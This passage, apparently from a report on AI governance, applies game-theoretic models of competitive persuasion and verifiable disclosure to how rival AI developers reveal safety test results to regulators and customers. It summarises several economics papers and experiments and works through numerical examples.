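| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 0 and 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| B alone | 0.3 | 0% | 70% |
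| A and B, uncoordinated | 0 and 1 | 30% | 100% |

The theory does not predict what A and B would reveal if they coordinated. One of them always wins, so their payoffs add up to 1 whatever the regulator learns, and every outcome counts as collusive. They also have little reason to coordinate. Silence gives B 0.3 more than full disclosure would and A 0.3 less, so a payment from B to A could at best leave both as well off as under full disclosure.

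### One technology, two developers

The result changes if A and B both use the same training method and the regulator must approve or reject the method itself. The prior probability that the method is safe is again 0.3, and the regulator approves it if it puts that probability at 0.5 or more. Each developer gets a payoff of 1 if the method is approved.

Both developers now have the same payoff and the same list, which contains a belief of 0 and every belief from 0.5 to 1. Silence is not an equilibrium, because it leaves the regulator's belief at 0.3, which is not on the list. For any *t* from 0.5 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the regulator's belief ends at either 0 or *t*, and the regulator approves with probability 0.3/*t*. This probability is 60% at *t* = 0.5, the best the developers could do together, and falls to 30% at *t* = 1, where they disclose everything.

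Full disclosure is an equilibrium here only because each developer's report makes the other's redundant. If B has published a perfect test, A cannot raise the chance of approval back to 60% by publishing less. Both would be better off if they withdrew their reports together, so they could end this equilibrium by coordinating. The outcome with 60% approval is more robust because one developer can produce it alone while the other publishes nothing.

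Gentzkow and Kamenica find it unappealing that the model allows full disclosure when every sender would rather avoid it. They point out that when one equilibrium is more informative than another, every sender likes the less informative one at least as well, which is a reason to expect the least informative. Here, the least informative equilibrium is the coordinated outcome, in which the regulator gains nothing from having two developers.

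The developers might still want to talk, if only to avoid testing twice. If each publishes the test that is best for a single developer, and the errors are independent, an unsafe method passes both with probability 9/49. The chance of approval then falls from 60% to

0.3 + 0.7 × 9/49 ≈ 0.43.

Adding an opponent helps the regulator far more. Let C be a developer that uses a different method and gains if the regulator rejects this one. C's list contains 1 and every belief below 0.5. Only 0 and 1 are on all three developers' lists, so A and B can no longer stop at 0.5. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that when there are already two or more senders, adding another can remove equilibria but not create them, and full disclosure always remains an equilibrium. However, C must be able to test the method as thoroughly as A and B can, which is doubtful if it has never trained a model that way.

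Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which the Blackwell order does not rank the coordinated outcome against an equilibrium, and competition leaves the receiver worse off. Both senders gain only if the receiver knows a major fact and stays unsure about a minor one. They reveal the major fact if they act jointly, but if they act separately they can end up in an equilibrium in which both have revealed the minor fact. Neither sender can then retract the minor fact or gain by revealing the major one.

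### Interests that are partly opposed

Most pairs of developers want some of the same things and compete over others. Gentzkow and Kamenica analyze a market in which two firms can each publish evidence about both products. Either both products are bad, only firm 2's is good, or both are good. Customers can buy from either firm or from neither, and their tastes vary. In every equilibrium, customers learn whether firm 2's product is the only good one, because one firm wants them to know and the other doesn't. If the products are alike, customers may not learn whether both are good or both are bad. With the article's numbers, equilibrium allows customers who know the products are alike to be left with any probability above about 0.59 that both are good.

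For AI developers, this means that competition would expose a weakness that only one model has, but could leave the public in doubt about a weakness that both share. The more correlated the two models' risks, the more of the important information competition would leave unclear.

Both developers may also want to keep attackers ignorant. In the article's example, two attorneys fight over the conviction of a confessed terrorist, and the court does not know whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. Neither attorney wants to reveal evidence that would help terrorist organisations decide how to train. Similarly, in the licence race, suppose attackers divide their effort between the two models and want to concentrate on the weaker one. Their loss is the square of the share of effort they spend on the wrong model. Each developer's payoff is *c* times that loss, plus 1 if it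 gets a licence.

With a prior of 0.3 and *c* between 4 and 25, the regulator's equilibrium posteriors lie between 0 and 1/2 − 1/√*c* or between 1/2 + 1/√*c* and 1. At *c* = 4 the only possible posteriors are 0 and 1, so the developers still reveal everything. At *c* = 16 the posteriors can be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. In the least informative equilibrium, the regulator's belief is then 0.25 with probability 0.9 and 0.75 with probability 0.1, and the regulator picks the safer model 75% of the time, compared with 70% if nobody discloses. At *c* = 25 the lower range reaches the prior, and silence becomes an equilibrium. Coordinating developers would reveal nothing at any of these values. A regulator that hears "publishing this would help attackers" from both developers in a licence race therefore cannot dismiss the argument as collusion, since developers acting separately may hold back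 for the same reason.

### When full disclosure is the only equilibrium

The licence race illustrates a more general result. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if some group of senders has payoffs that always sum to the same constant and at least one of them has a payoff that is not a straight line between any two states. The second condition excludes senders who have nothing to gain or lose on average from testing. If A's sales rose in exact proportion to the regulator's belief, and B's fell in the same proportion, no test could change either developer's expected sales, and every outcome would be an equilibrium.

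This result holds even when developers cannot aim their tests. Ravindran and Cui, in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, let senders choose any test but allow the tests' errors to be independent. They find that the senders reveal the state in every equilibrium if and only if their payoffs are "globally nonlinear", a condition much like Gentzkow and Kamenica's. With two states, the condition requires only that at least one sender prefers some outcomes to others.

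Either of two opposed senders can always reveal the state, so in equilibrium neither gets less than it would under full disclosure. Their payoffs have a constant sum, so neither gets more either. If the regulator sometimes remains in doubt, some of its uncertain beliefs favour one sender and some favour the other. Ravindran and Cui show that at least one sender could then publish a test with a nearly conclusive result, move enough of the regulator's beliefs into the region that favours it, and do better than under full disclosure. An outcome that leaves the regulator in doubt therefore can't be an equilibrium.

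A regulator usually faces more states than it has actions, so under this theorem not every equilibrium has full disclosure. The regulator loses little, because when the receiver has a finite number of actions, the senders almost always reveal enough for it to choose the best one. Ravindran and Cui also find that the result can fail if only a few tests are available, but that a version of it holds if each sender has a single suitable test and can repeat it as often as it likes. Two developers competing for one licence might therefore need far fewer kinds of test than the full set, although each would still need evidence about which model is safer.

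Li and Rong show in *Full disclosure in competitive Bayesian persuasion* that full disclosure is the only equilibrium, whatever the receiver wants and whatever information is available, if and only if the two senders' preferences are opposed to the same degree in every state. In a particular setting, a weaker condition can be enough. For example, if the winner of the licence had to pay damages whenever its model turned out to be the less safe one, the developers' stakes would differ between states, but the concave-closure rule would still leave only the beliefs 0 and 1, which means full disclosure.

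*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a related condition for a user who consults models from several AI providers. The providers have differing aims, and each commits to a rule for how its model converses. The condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant, comes close to the user's own payoff. The paper's example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each from a company that wants good treatment but also favours its own drugs. If every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel in the average. The doctor then does as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided that such a model could lead her to her best decision. The paper also compares 100 simulated AI raters, made by rewording one prompt, with the rater they were meant to imitate. A weighted combination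 matched that rater substantially better than any single simulated rater did. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the providers share. If every company wanted doctors to prescribe more drugs overall, the condition could fail, much as two developers with a common interest in approval can leave a regulator underinformed.

### Independent tests, random choices and taking turns

Gentzkow and Kamenica's result that adding senders cannot reduce information assumes that signals can be correlated in any way, senders move simultaneously, and no sender randomises over signals. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, show by example that adding senders can reduce information if any one of these assumptions fails.

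For example, independent errors can do this when a regulator has three options. Suppose the regulator bans a model if it puts the probability that the model is safe below 0.2, allows a restricted release if the probability is at least 0.2 but below 0.5, and allows a full release if it is 0.5 or higher. The prior is 0.45. Both developers have a stake in the same model. A gets 1 from a full release and nothing otherwise, while B gets 1 from a full release and 0.5 from a restricted one. Alone, A would choose a test that moves the regulator's belief to either 0 or 0.5, which leads to a full release 90% of the time.

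When B also discloses, its preferred test leaves the regulator's belief that the model is safe at 0.5 with probability 5/6 and at 0.2 otherwise. If A could retest only the cases that B's test had failed, it would raise the belief to 0.5 in some of them and lower it to 0 in the rest, and the chance of a full release would rise from 83% to 90%. But because the two tests' errors are independent, A has to test every case. To raise a belief of 0.2 to 0.5, A's test must be strict enough to pass only a quarter of unsafe models. That test would also fail many of the unsafe models that B's test had passed, and the chance of a full release would drop to 59%. No other independent test is better for A than disclosing nothing, so A discloses nothing. The regulator's belief ends up at 0.2 or 0.5, which is less informative than what A would have revealed alone.

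This is only one of the equilibria, since A could also publish its favourite test while B stays silent. But the less informative equilibrium could not exist if A could aim. The developers' interests also have to overlap, as they do in this example, because Ravindran and Cui's results rule out such a loss between strictly opposed senders who have a wide enough choice of tests.

Randomising causes a similar problem. If B picks at random between two tests, A must choose its own test without knowing which one B will run. A follow-up that suits one of B's tests may reveal too much or too little after the other. For this reason, Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that their rule does not identify equilibria in which senders randomise. A developer that kept its test plan secret until publication could create much the same problem for its rival.

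When developers take turns, the second can tailor its disclosure to what the first has revealed, so the first must anticipate the response. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) shows that taking turns never produces a more informative equilibrium than moving simultaneously, and produces a less informative one whenever there are only two states. In the example of the shared training method, full disclosure was an equilibrium because neither developer could undo the other's report. If A moves first, full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium, because A can publish the test that gives a 60% chance of approval, knowing that B will not want to add to it.

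Li and Norman also find that adding a sender who moves before all the others cannot make the equilibrium less informative, though adding one later in the sequence can. This result implies that an outside evaluator should report before the developers if it wants to be sure of not reducing disclosure.

Taking turns does no such harm in the licence race. If A moves first and leaves the regulator at a belief μ above 0.5, B will reply with a test that cuts A's chance of winning to about 2μ − 1. A belief of 0.75 then gives A only about a 50% chance of winning, and A can reach that belief at most 40% of the time, so its overall chance is at most about 20%. A does better by revealing everything, which lets it win 30% of the time.

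### A laboratory test with opposed senders

*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested this prediction on 197 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. The computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour. In one treatment, with 92 students, a single sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. In the other, with 105 students, the sender also faced an opponent, who earned money whenever the receiver guessed blue. Everyone kept the same role for 30 paid rounds but met different partners.

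The red sender chose one of three detectors. The full detector always showed the true colour, and another showed nothing. The partial detector always showed red for a red ball, but it also showed red for a fifth of blue balls. The opponent saw the red sender's detector and its result, then chose from a similar set whose partial detector sometimes showed blue for a red ball. The receiver saw both detectors and their results before guessing. The two detectors' errors were independent.

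A red sender without an opponent should choose the partial detector, which makes red the better guess 44% of the time instead of 30%. With an opponent, it should choose the full detector, because if it chose the partial one, the opponent could respond with its own partial detector and cut the 44% to 24%. The students did shift toward the full detector when they had an opponent, but much less than they should have.

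| Red sender's choice | Without an opponent | With an opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full detector | 25% | 34% |
| Partial detector | 66% | 48% |
| No information | 9% | 17% |

Wu and Ye measure information by how often a receiver who reasoned perfectly would guess right. That rate rose from 87.9% without an opponent to 95.6% with one, where theory predicts 100%. The share of guesses that receivers actually got right rose from 86% to 93%. Both increases are statistically significant.

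Only 27% of the gain in information came from red senders choosing better detectors, and the other 73% came from what the opponent added. The drop in the use of the partial detector was significant, but the rise in the use of the full one was not (*p* = 0.14). The rise became significant when Wu and Ye excluded senders who had chosen to give no information more than twice in the last ten rounds, reasoning that these senders may not have understood the game. The abstract of the 2023 journal version reports that red senders with an opponent used the full detector more often. The figures for the whole sample seem the safer guide, since the exclusion depends on how students behaved in the experiment.

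Other players' mistakes partly justified the red senders' departure from the theory. After a red result from the partial detector, an opponent's best reply was to use their own partial detector, but 31% used the full detector and 14% used neither. Receivers who then saw two imperfect detectors disagree made the better guess only 77% of the time. As a result, the full and partial detectors earned red senders about the same. Wu and Ye fit the choices with a quantal response model, in which people make a mistake less often the more it costs them. This model also predicts that red senders will choose the partial detector most often.

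The experiment had no treatment in which two senders wanted the same guess, so it cannot separate the effect of opposed interests from the effect of hearing from a second source. It suggests that a regulator relying on two rival developers should expect to learn more from what the second publishes than from any increase in the first's candour. This benefit depends on the second developer being able to test the first's model, and on the regulator knowing what to conclude when two imperfect reports disagree.

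## What changes when the two models are likely to share the same risks?

If a customer must choose one of two models and each developer can test only its own, correlated risks can increase or reduce disclosure. A correlation close to its maximum pushes both developers towards full disclosure when one model looked safer from the start, but correlation makes both disclose less when the two looked equally safe.

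### The game with independent risks

*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) solves the game for independent risks and equal priors. Each developer commits to a test of its own model. The customer sees all the results and picks the model that looks most likely to be safe, or picks at random if there is a tie. A developer gets 1 if the customer picks its model and 0 otherwise. Au and Kawai prove that the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium.

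With two developers and priors of 0.3, each uses a test that leaves the customer's belief that its model is safe equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6. If B does this, a result that puts the belief about A's model at *p* wins with probability *p*/0.6, for any *p* up to 0.6. Because this probability rises linearly with *p*, every test that keeps the belief in that range gives A the same chance of winning, 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. Pushing the belief above 0.6 would lower A's chance, because A already wins for certain at 0.6. The best test for a single developer, which produces beliefs of 0 and 0.5, fails here because B could respond with a test that sometimes produces a belief just above 0.5. In equilibrium the customer gets a safe model 40% of the time, compared with 30% under silence and 51% under full disclosure.

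A third developer makes a middling result less likely to win. With three developers and priors still at 0.3, beliefs range up to 0.9, and each developer's result leaves the belief about its model below 0.1 a third of the time instead of a sixth. Au and Kawai show that each developer discloses more as the number of developers grows, and approaches full disclosure as that number goes to infinity.

*Competition in Information Disclosure* extends the analysis to two senders with unequal priors and finds that a sender discloses more when its opponent's prior is higher. Suppose A's model is safe with probability 0.8 and B's with probability 0.5. Against a rival with the same prior, B would disclose so that the customer's belief in its model's safety was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Against A, B proves its model safe 46.9% of the time and unsafe 37.5% of the time, and leaves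 the customer in doubt the remaining 15.6%. A proves its model safe 75% of the time and otherwise leaves the customer's belief in its safety below 0.4. The customer ends up with a safe model 89.6% of the time, compared with 90% under full disclosure.

The developer that publishes first is at a disadvantage. Suppose both priors are 0.3 and A publishes before B chooses its test, so B only has to beat A's result. A's best test is equally likely to leave the customer's belief that A's model is safe at 0 or 0.6. If it is 0.6, B chooses a test that has a 50% chance of raising the customer's belief in B's model to just above 0.6. A therefore wins 25% of the time, instead of the 50% it wins when both move together. The customer does slightly better, getting a safe model 45% of the time instead of 40%. Taking turns did not help the customer in the earlier example of the shared training method, where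 either developer could test the same thing.

These results allow any test, however finely graded, but *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* restricts two firms to pass-or-fail tests of a difficulty they choose, with product quality on a continuous scale. When the firms choose their own tests, the customer picks the worse product about 23.1% of the time. If both must take the same test, the error rate is at least 25%. If the customer instead sets one test that a third of products fail and another that two-thirds fail, the error rate drops to about 16.7%. A regulator that made every developer take an identical pass-or-fail test would therefore pick the better model less often than one that let developers choose their tests. The tests developers choose are a little too hard, and banning those that more than 79% of products would fail lowers the error rate, but only to just under 23%.

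The equilibrium is also somewhat sensitive to its assumptions. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Competitive Information Disclosure with Multiple Receivers*, find that it is no longer unique when two senders compete for several customers and can tell each one something different. Du, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders*, show that there may be no equilibrium when the senders are unequal, although one always exists if no single quality level has positive probability. For example, suppose A's model is worth 1 to the customer if it is safe and has a 0.7 prior probability of being safe, while B's is worth 2 if safe and has a prior of 0.1. A will sometimes prove its model safe, and B then wants the customer's belief that B's model is safe to be just above 0.5. B has no best choice, because for any belief above 0.5, a slightly lower one that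 is still above 0.5 would be better.

### How high the correlation can go

Two models can be perfectly correlated only if they are equally likely to be safe. Otherwise the safer model must sometimes be safe when the other isn't. If A's prior *a* is at least as high as B's prior *b*, both models can be safe with probability at most *b*, and the correlation between their safety cannot exceed

√[ *b*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *b*)) ].

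For priors of 0.8 and 0.5, the limit is 0.5. At that limit, both models are safe with probability 0.5, only A's is safe with probability 0.3, only B's is safe with probability 0, and neither is safe with probability 0.2.

At the maximum correlation, proof that B's model is safe raises the probability that A's is safe from 0.8 to 1, so B only gets a tie. Under independence, the same proof would win B the customer whenever A had not proved its own model safe. Proof that A's model is safe helps B less, raising the probability that B's is safe from 0.5 to 0.625.

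This also means that how strong a correlation of 0.5 is depends on the developers' priors. It is the highest possible correlation for these two developers, but only half the maximum for two developers with equal priors.

### The weaker developer's handicap

The same two economists later solved the two-developer game with positively correlated risks, and proved that it too has exactly one equilibrium. Their motivating example is two universities whose grading policies reveal how good their graduates are. The graduates come through the same school system, so one university's grades are also evidence about the other's students. As before, each developer can test only its own model. The two tests' errors are independent, so their results are correlated only because the risks are.

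The customer now uses both results to judge each model. Let a developer's own odds be *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that its model is safe given only its own result. The customer prefers B when B's own odds are more than *K* times A's, where

*K* = [Pr(only A safe) / Pr(only B safe)] × [prior odds of B / prior odds of A].

Under independence, *K* is 1 and the customer compares the two results directly. With priors of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B and a correlation of 0.4, the probability that both models are safe is 0.48, that only A's is safe 0.32, that only B's is safe 0.02, and that neither is safe 0.18. *K* is then 16 × 1/4 = 4. If A says nothing, its odds stay at 4, and B must reach odds of 16 to win, which is a probability of 0.94 rather than the anything above 0.8 that it would need under independence.

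When the two models are likely to share the same risks, good news about B's model also makes A's look safer. A moderately good result is then no longer enough for B to catch up, so B has to aim for something close to proof of safety. The economists call this the underdog-handicap effect. A has to aim for near-proof too, because B's near-proofs beat A's middling results. The economists compare this to a price war, in which one seller's cut gives the other a reason to cut too.

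### The good-news curse

Correlation also changes what each developer expects from its rival. If B's model is safe, A's probably is too, so B tends to get its best results when A has strong results too. The economists call this the good-news curse.

Suppose A discloses everything and B has proved its model safe. B wins outright if A's model is unsafe and half the time if A's is safe. If the two models' risks are independent, A's model is safe with probability 0.8, which gives B a 60% chance of winning. At a correlation of 0.4, A's model is safe with probability 0.96 when B's is safe, and B's chance falls to 52%. B therefore gains less from proof and has less reason to look for it.

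The curse can even make a developer less likely to win after good news than after bad news. In equilibrium at a correlation of 0.4, A wins 71% of the time after proving its model safe, but 84% of the time after a result that leaves the customer's probability that the model is safe barely above zero. After such a bad result, B's model has about a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, and B usually reveals this. A cannot exploit this by producing bad results more often, because the customer's probability that A's model is safe must still average 0.8.

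### Which effect wins

If the priors differ and the correlation is high enough, the handicap outweighs the curse. As the correlation approaches its maximum, both developers' equilibrium tests approach full disclosure. Solving the game for priors of 0.8 and 0.5 gives these results:

| Correlation | A proves its model safe | Otherwise, A's own result is at most | B proves its model safe | B proves its model unsafe | Customer picks B |
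| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75.0% | 0.40 | 46.9% | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 0.25 | 76.2% | 0.31 | 47.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| 0.4 | 78.1% | 0.17 | 48.8% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Approaching 0.5 | 80% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Disclosure rises at every step for this pair, but it was nearly complete at the start. Most of the change is in how willing B is to prove its own model unsafe.

When the priors are equal, *K* is 1 at every correlation, so there is no underdog and only the curse remains. Each developer discloses less as the correlation rises, but never stops entirely. With both priors at 0.5, a developer's own result falls between 0.25 and 0.75 half the time when the risks are independent, and about 63% of the time as the correlation approaches 1.

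Any difference between the priors is enough for full disclosure as the correlation approaches its maximum, but a small difference has little effect until the correlation is very high. With priors of 0.52 and 0.50, the maximum correlation is 0.96, and *K* is 1.08 at a correlation of 0.5, 2.1 at 0.9 and 7.8 at 0.95. Two developers with nearly equal reputations would therefore probably disclose less as their risks became moderately correlated, and start to disclose more only when the correlation was close to its maximum.

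The extra disclosure does little for a customer who must pick one model. With priors of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B and independent risks, such a customer gets a safe model 80% of the time by always choosing A and at most 90% of the time by learning everything. That upper limit falls to 82% at a correlation of 0.4 and to 80% at the maximum correlation. At the maximum, the developers reveal everything, but A's model is always safe if B's is, so the customer can do no better than always choosing A. The information would still be valuable to someone who could refuse both models, such as a regulator, or who could take precautions with the chosen model.

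Nor does correlation give these developers a reason to coordinate, since one of them always wins, as in the licence race.

A different game suggests that the customer could learn more by reading only one developer's report. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), the receiver sees every sender's reporting rule but then hears from only one sender. The senders' interests can be correlated in almost any way, as long as each sender thinks there is some chance that the others want what the receiver wants. In every equilibrium, the receiver learns everything it needs. If A's rule were less than fully informative and the receiver always chose it, B could offer a slightly improved version and be chosen instead.

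In one of their examples, a policy is good with probability 0.5, and each of two experts almost certainly wants it adopted whether or not it is good. A policymaker who consults one expert always decides correctly, but one who consults both can end up in an equilibrium where the decision is right barely more than half the time. But each expert in this game knows whether the policy is good. The AI equivalent would be a developer that knew which of the two models was safer, and a developer with access only to its own model doesn't know that.

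### When the customer can refuse both models

*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) also lets the customer choose neither model. Each developer still commits to a reporting rule before privately observing whether its own model is safe, unlike in a game where the developers already hold their findings. It knows about the other developer's model only through the prior. The customer gains 1 from choosing a safe model, loses 1 from choosing an unsafe one and gets 0 from choosing neither, so it picks the model more likely to be safe if that probability is at least 0.5.

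Let *x* be the prior probability that both models are safe, *y* that only A's is and *z* that only B's is. Let *t* be the probability that the customer picks A when the two look equally safe. Teja and colleagues prove that complete honesty by both developers is an equilibrium if and only if

*t* × *x* ≥ *y* and (1 − *t*) × *x* ≥ *z*.

The first condition compares what A would lose and gain by being vague. Suppose B is honest. If A is honest too, it wins whenever only its model is safe, and it wins a share *t* of the cases in which both are. If A lets some unsafe models pass, a pass no longer proves that its model is safe, so it loses whenever B has proof. But it can then sell some unsafe models when B's is unsafe too. The customer buys only if at least half of the models that pass in those cases are safe, so A can gain at most *y*. Honesty is best for A if the loss, *t* × *x*, is at least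 *y*. The second condition is the same comparison for B.

In one of the paper's examples, both models are safe with probability 0.49, each is the only safe one with probability 0.15, and the customer breaks ties with a fair coin. If A reports honestly, it wins with probability 0.15 + 0.245 = 0.395, and no other reporting rule does better. In the other example, all four combinations are equally likely. A then wins with probability 0.375 by reporting honestly if ties go to a coin flip, but it would win with probability 0.5 by always claiming to be safe, so honesty is no longer its best rule.

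Correlation helps because it turns cases with one safe model into cases with two or none. With equal priors and a fair coin, the conditions hold if the probability that both models are safe is at least twice the probability that only A's is. The correlation must be at least about 0.52 for priors of 0.3, and at least one third for priors of 0.5. No correlation is needed for priors of two-thirds or more, since both models are already safe often enough. Two developers with good reputations might therefore be honest even if their risks were unrelated.

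With unequal priors, full honesty can depend on how the customer breaks ties. For priors of 0.8 and 0.5, breaking ties with a fair coin never supports full honesty, because A's is the only safe model too often at any correlation the pair can have. A customer who favours A in ties can get full honesty once the correlation reaches one-sixth. At a correlation of 0.4, any *t* between about 0.67 and 0.96 supports it. A loses more by being vague when ties favour it, and B is so rarely the only safe choice that a small share of the ties is enough to keep it honest.

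The option to refuse also gives the developers a shared interest in getting the customer to buy, which they lacked when the customer had to choose one of them. At a correlation of 0.4, honest developers make a sale only if at least one model is safe, which happens 82% of the time. If they agreed to disclose nothing, the customer would rely on the prior probability of 0.8 that A's model is safe and always buy from A. A could then pay B for its silence and leave both better off. Coordination would therefore reveal less than competition here, even though neither developer can test the other's model.

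### Committing to a decision rule

A customer that commits to a decision rule before the developers choose what to report can make honesty an equilibrium for every prior that gives all four combinations some probability. Teja and colleagues give a simple rule that does this. After seeing the reports, the customer picks A with probability

Pr(only A safe) + *t* × Pr(both safe),

picks B with probability Pr(only B safe) + (1 − *t*) × Pr(both safe), and otherwise picks neither. If the reports leave A's model safe with probability 0.9 and prove B's unsafe, the customer picks A 90% of the time and nobody 10% of the time.

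The customer's beliefs must average to the prior, so A's overall chance of winning is *y* + *t* × *x* whatever either developer reports. A therefore gains nothing by being vague, and honesty is a best response. If both developers are honest, the customer gets a safe model if there is one and refuses both otherwise, which is the best result any decision rule could achieve.

But under this rule A does equally well if it reveals nothing, so silence by both developers is also an equilibrium. When all four combinations are equally likely, the customer's expected gain is 0.75 if both are honest and 0 if both are silent. Teja and colleagues note that their rules guarantee that an honest equilibrium exists, but not that every equilibrium is equally good for the customer.

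The customer could avoid the indifference with a blunter rule, refusing any model not proved safe and flipping a coin if both are proved safe. A developer would then gain nothing from a vague report, so it would strictly prefer to prove its model safe whenever the model was safe. But this rule works only if safety can be proved, and with imperfect tests the customer might have to refuse every model. Both rules also require the customer to turn down models it would rather accept. A regulator might find it especially hard to defend rejecting one application in ten by lottery.

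Teja and colleagues acknowledge that they have not examined what happens when the customer misjudges the prior or has limited reasoning ability, and that nobody has tested the rules on real people. They also assume that neither developer has inside knowledge of the other's model, but concede that in practice each may have some.

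## What if the developers already hold the findings?

A developer that already holds its results chooses only what to publish. In most of the games so far, a developer could commit to a test or a reporting rule before it knew the result. But an engineer may notice odd behaviour during training, or a routine evaluation may turn up a weakness, and the company then has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. This is the game of verifiable disclosure. What two developers publish depends on whether publishing or hiding is more burdensome, and on whether they hold separate evidence or the same evidence.

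### Unraveling

In the earlier example, the regulator could treat silence as proof of an unsafe model. The same reasoning works when the evidence comes in degrees. Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. The regulator knows that the developer has the score, and the developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible. If developers stayed silent whatever their score, the regulator would estimate 3, so a developer with a 4 or a 5 would do better to publish. Silent developers would then average 2, so a developer with a 3 would publish too. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so a developer with a 2 would also publish. The regulator can therefore conclude that a silent developer has a 1.

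Economists call this process unraveling, an idea that goes back to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). It can happen with a single developer, as long as the regulator draws the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' aims. If she is not, competition generally isn't enough on its own, but it can compensate when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition as having, in each state of the world, some sender who wants that state known. Vaccari (2023) points out that relying on interested parties in this way also requires consequences for misreporting that are severe enough to deter it.

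Unraveling is incomplete in the laboratory. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) gave each sender a private number from 1 to 5, which the sender could reveal or withhold but not misstate. A receiver guessed the number, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher. In a second treatment, two senders with independently drawn numbers faced one receiver, who also named a preferred sender. The preferred sender had a 75% chance of being the one paid.

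| Sender's number | Revealed, one sender | Revealed, two senders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Theory predicts that every sender with a 2 or more reveals it in both treatments. Competition moved senders closer to this, with significant increases in disclosure of 2, 3 and 4. Receivers' guesses about hidden numbers did not differ significantly between treatments, but receivers earned more on average because senders hid fewer numbers and left them less to guess. A regulator that trusts silence too much might likewise benefit from having two developers compete for its preference. But Sheth's senders competed for a prize and had unrelated numbers, so the experiment does not show what happens when two developers hold evidence about the same hazard.

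### A developer that may have found nothing

Unraveling stops if the regulator can't tell a developer that is hiding something from one that has found nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Later models borrow Dye's assumption that the sender may have no information and can't prove that it has none. An AI developer is often in this position, since it can publish test results but can hardly prove that its staff never noticed a problem.

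Let *p* be the probability that the developer holds a finding, and describe each finding by the probability it gives that the model is safe. A finding of 0.7, for example, would leave the regulator 70% sure of safety. If the developer wants this belief to be high, it will publish findings above some threshold *t* and withhold the rest. The regulator's belief after silence is then

η(*t*) = [(1 − *p*) × π + *p* × *F*(*t*) × *m*(*t*)] / [1 − *p* + *p* × *F*(*t*)],

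where π is the prior, *F*(*t*) is the share of findings below the threshold and *m*(*t*) is their average. This is a weighted average of the prior, which is the right belief if the developer has found nothing, and *m*(*t*), which is the right belief if it is hiding something.

The uniform example, in which findings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, is easy to solve. With a prior of 0.5 and a 0.5 chance of holding a finding, the formula becomes

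η(*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*)).

At the threshold, the developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so *t* = η(*t*). This gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, or *t* ≈ 0.41. The developer publishes findings above 0.41 and stays silent about the rest, which looks the same as having found nothing.

The threshold falls as the regulator assigns a higher probability to the developer holding a finding. It is 0.49 when that probability is 0.1 and 0.24 when it is 0.9, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 1, which is the unraveling result again. A regulator could therefore get more disclosure by learning which tests a developer has run, even without seeing the results.

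### Adding costs and a second developer

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, add a second sender to Dye's game and let publication or concealment carry a cost. All the findings in their model concern a single fact, which for AI developers could be whether a training method they both use is safe. Each developer holds a finding with a probability that does not depend on whether the other has one. The findings are correlated because both depend on the same fact, but they are independent given that fact, so a regulator that already knew whether the method was safe would learn nothing more about B's finding from A's. In the terms used earlier, the developers share a risk, but neither their test errors nor their discoveries are correlated.

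The developers report at the same time. Each developer's payoff rises or falls in exact proportion to the regulator's belief, and publishing subtracts *c* from that payoff. A positive *c* is a disclosure cost, such as the expense of legal review or the harm from showing rivals something useful. A negative *c* is a concealment cost, which can come from a guilty conscience, legal penalties or the risk of exposure. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If both costs exist, *c* is the disclosure cost minus the concealment cost.

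A lone developer publishes a finding *t* only if *t* − *c* is at least as high as the belief silence would produce. In the uniform example, a disclosure cost of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.41 to 0.52, and a concealment cost of 0.1 lowers it to 0.32. The last column of the table shows the result of the same example for two developers who both want approval and use the same threshold.

| Net cost | Threshold, one developer | Regulator's belief after silence, one developer | Threshold, two developers |
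| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Disclosure cost of 0.1 | 0.518 | 0.418 | 0.531 |
| Concealment cost of 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.418 | 0.306 |

The second developer doesn't change how much the first publishes if neither disclosure nor concealment is costly. It makes the first publish less if disclosure is costly, and more if concealment is costly. Kartik and colleagues prove this in general. In economics terms, the two disclosures are strategic substitutes when there is a disclosure cost (each developer publishes less as the other publishes more) and strategic complements when there is a concealment cost (each publishes more as the other does).

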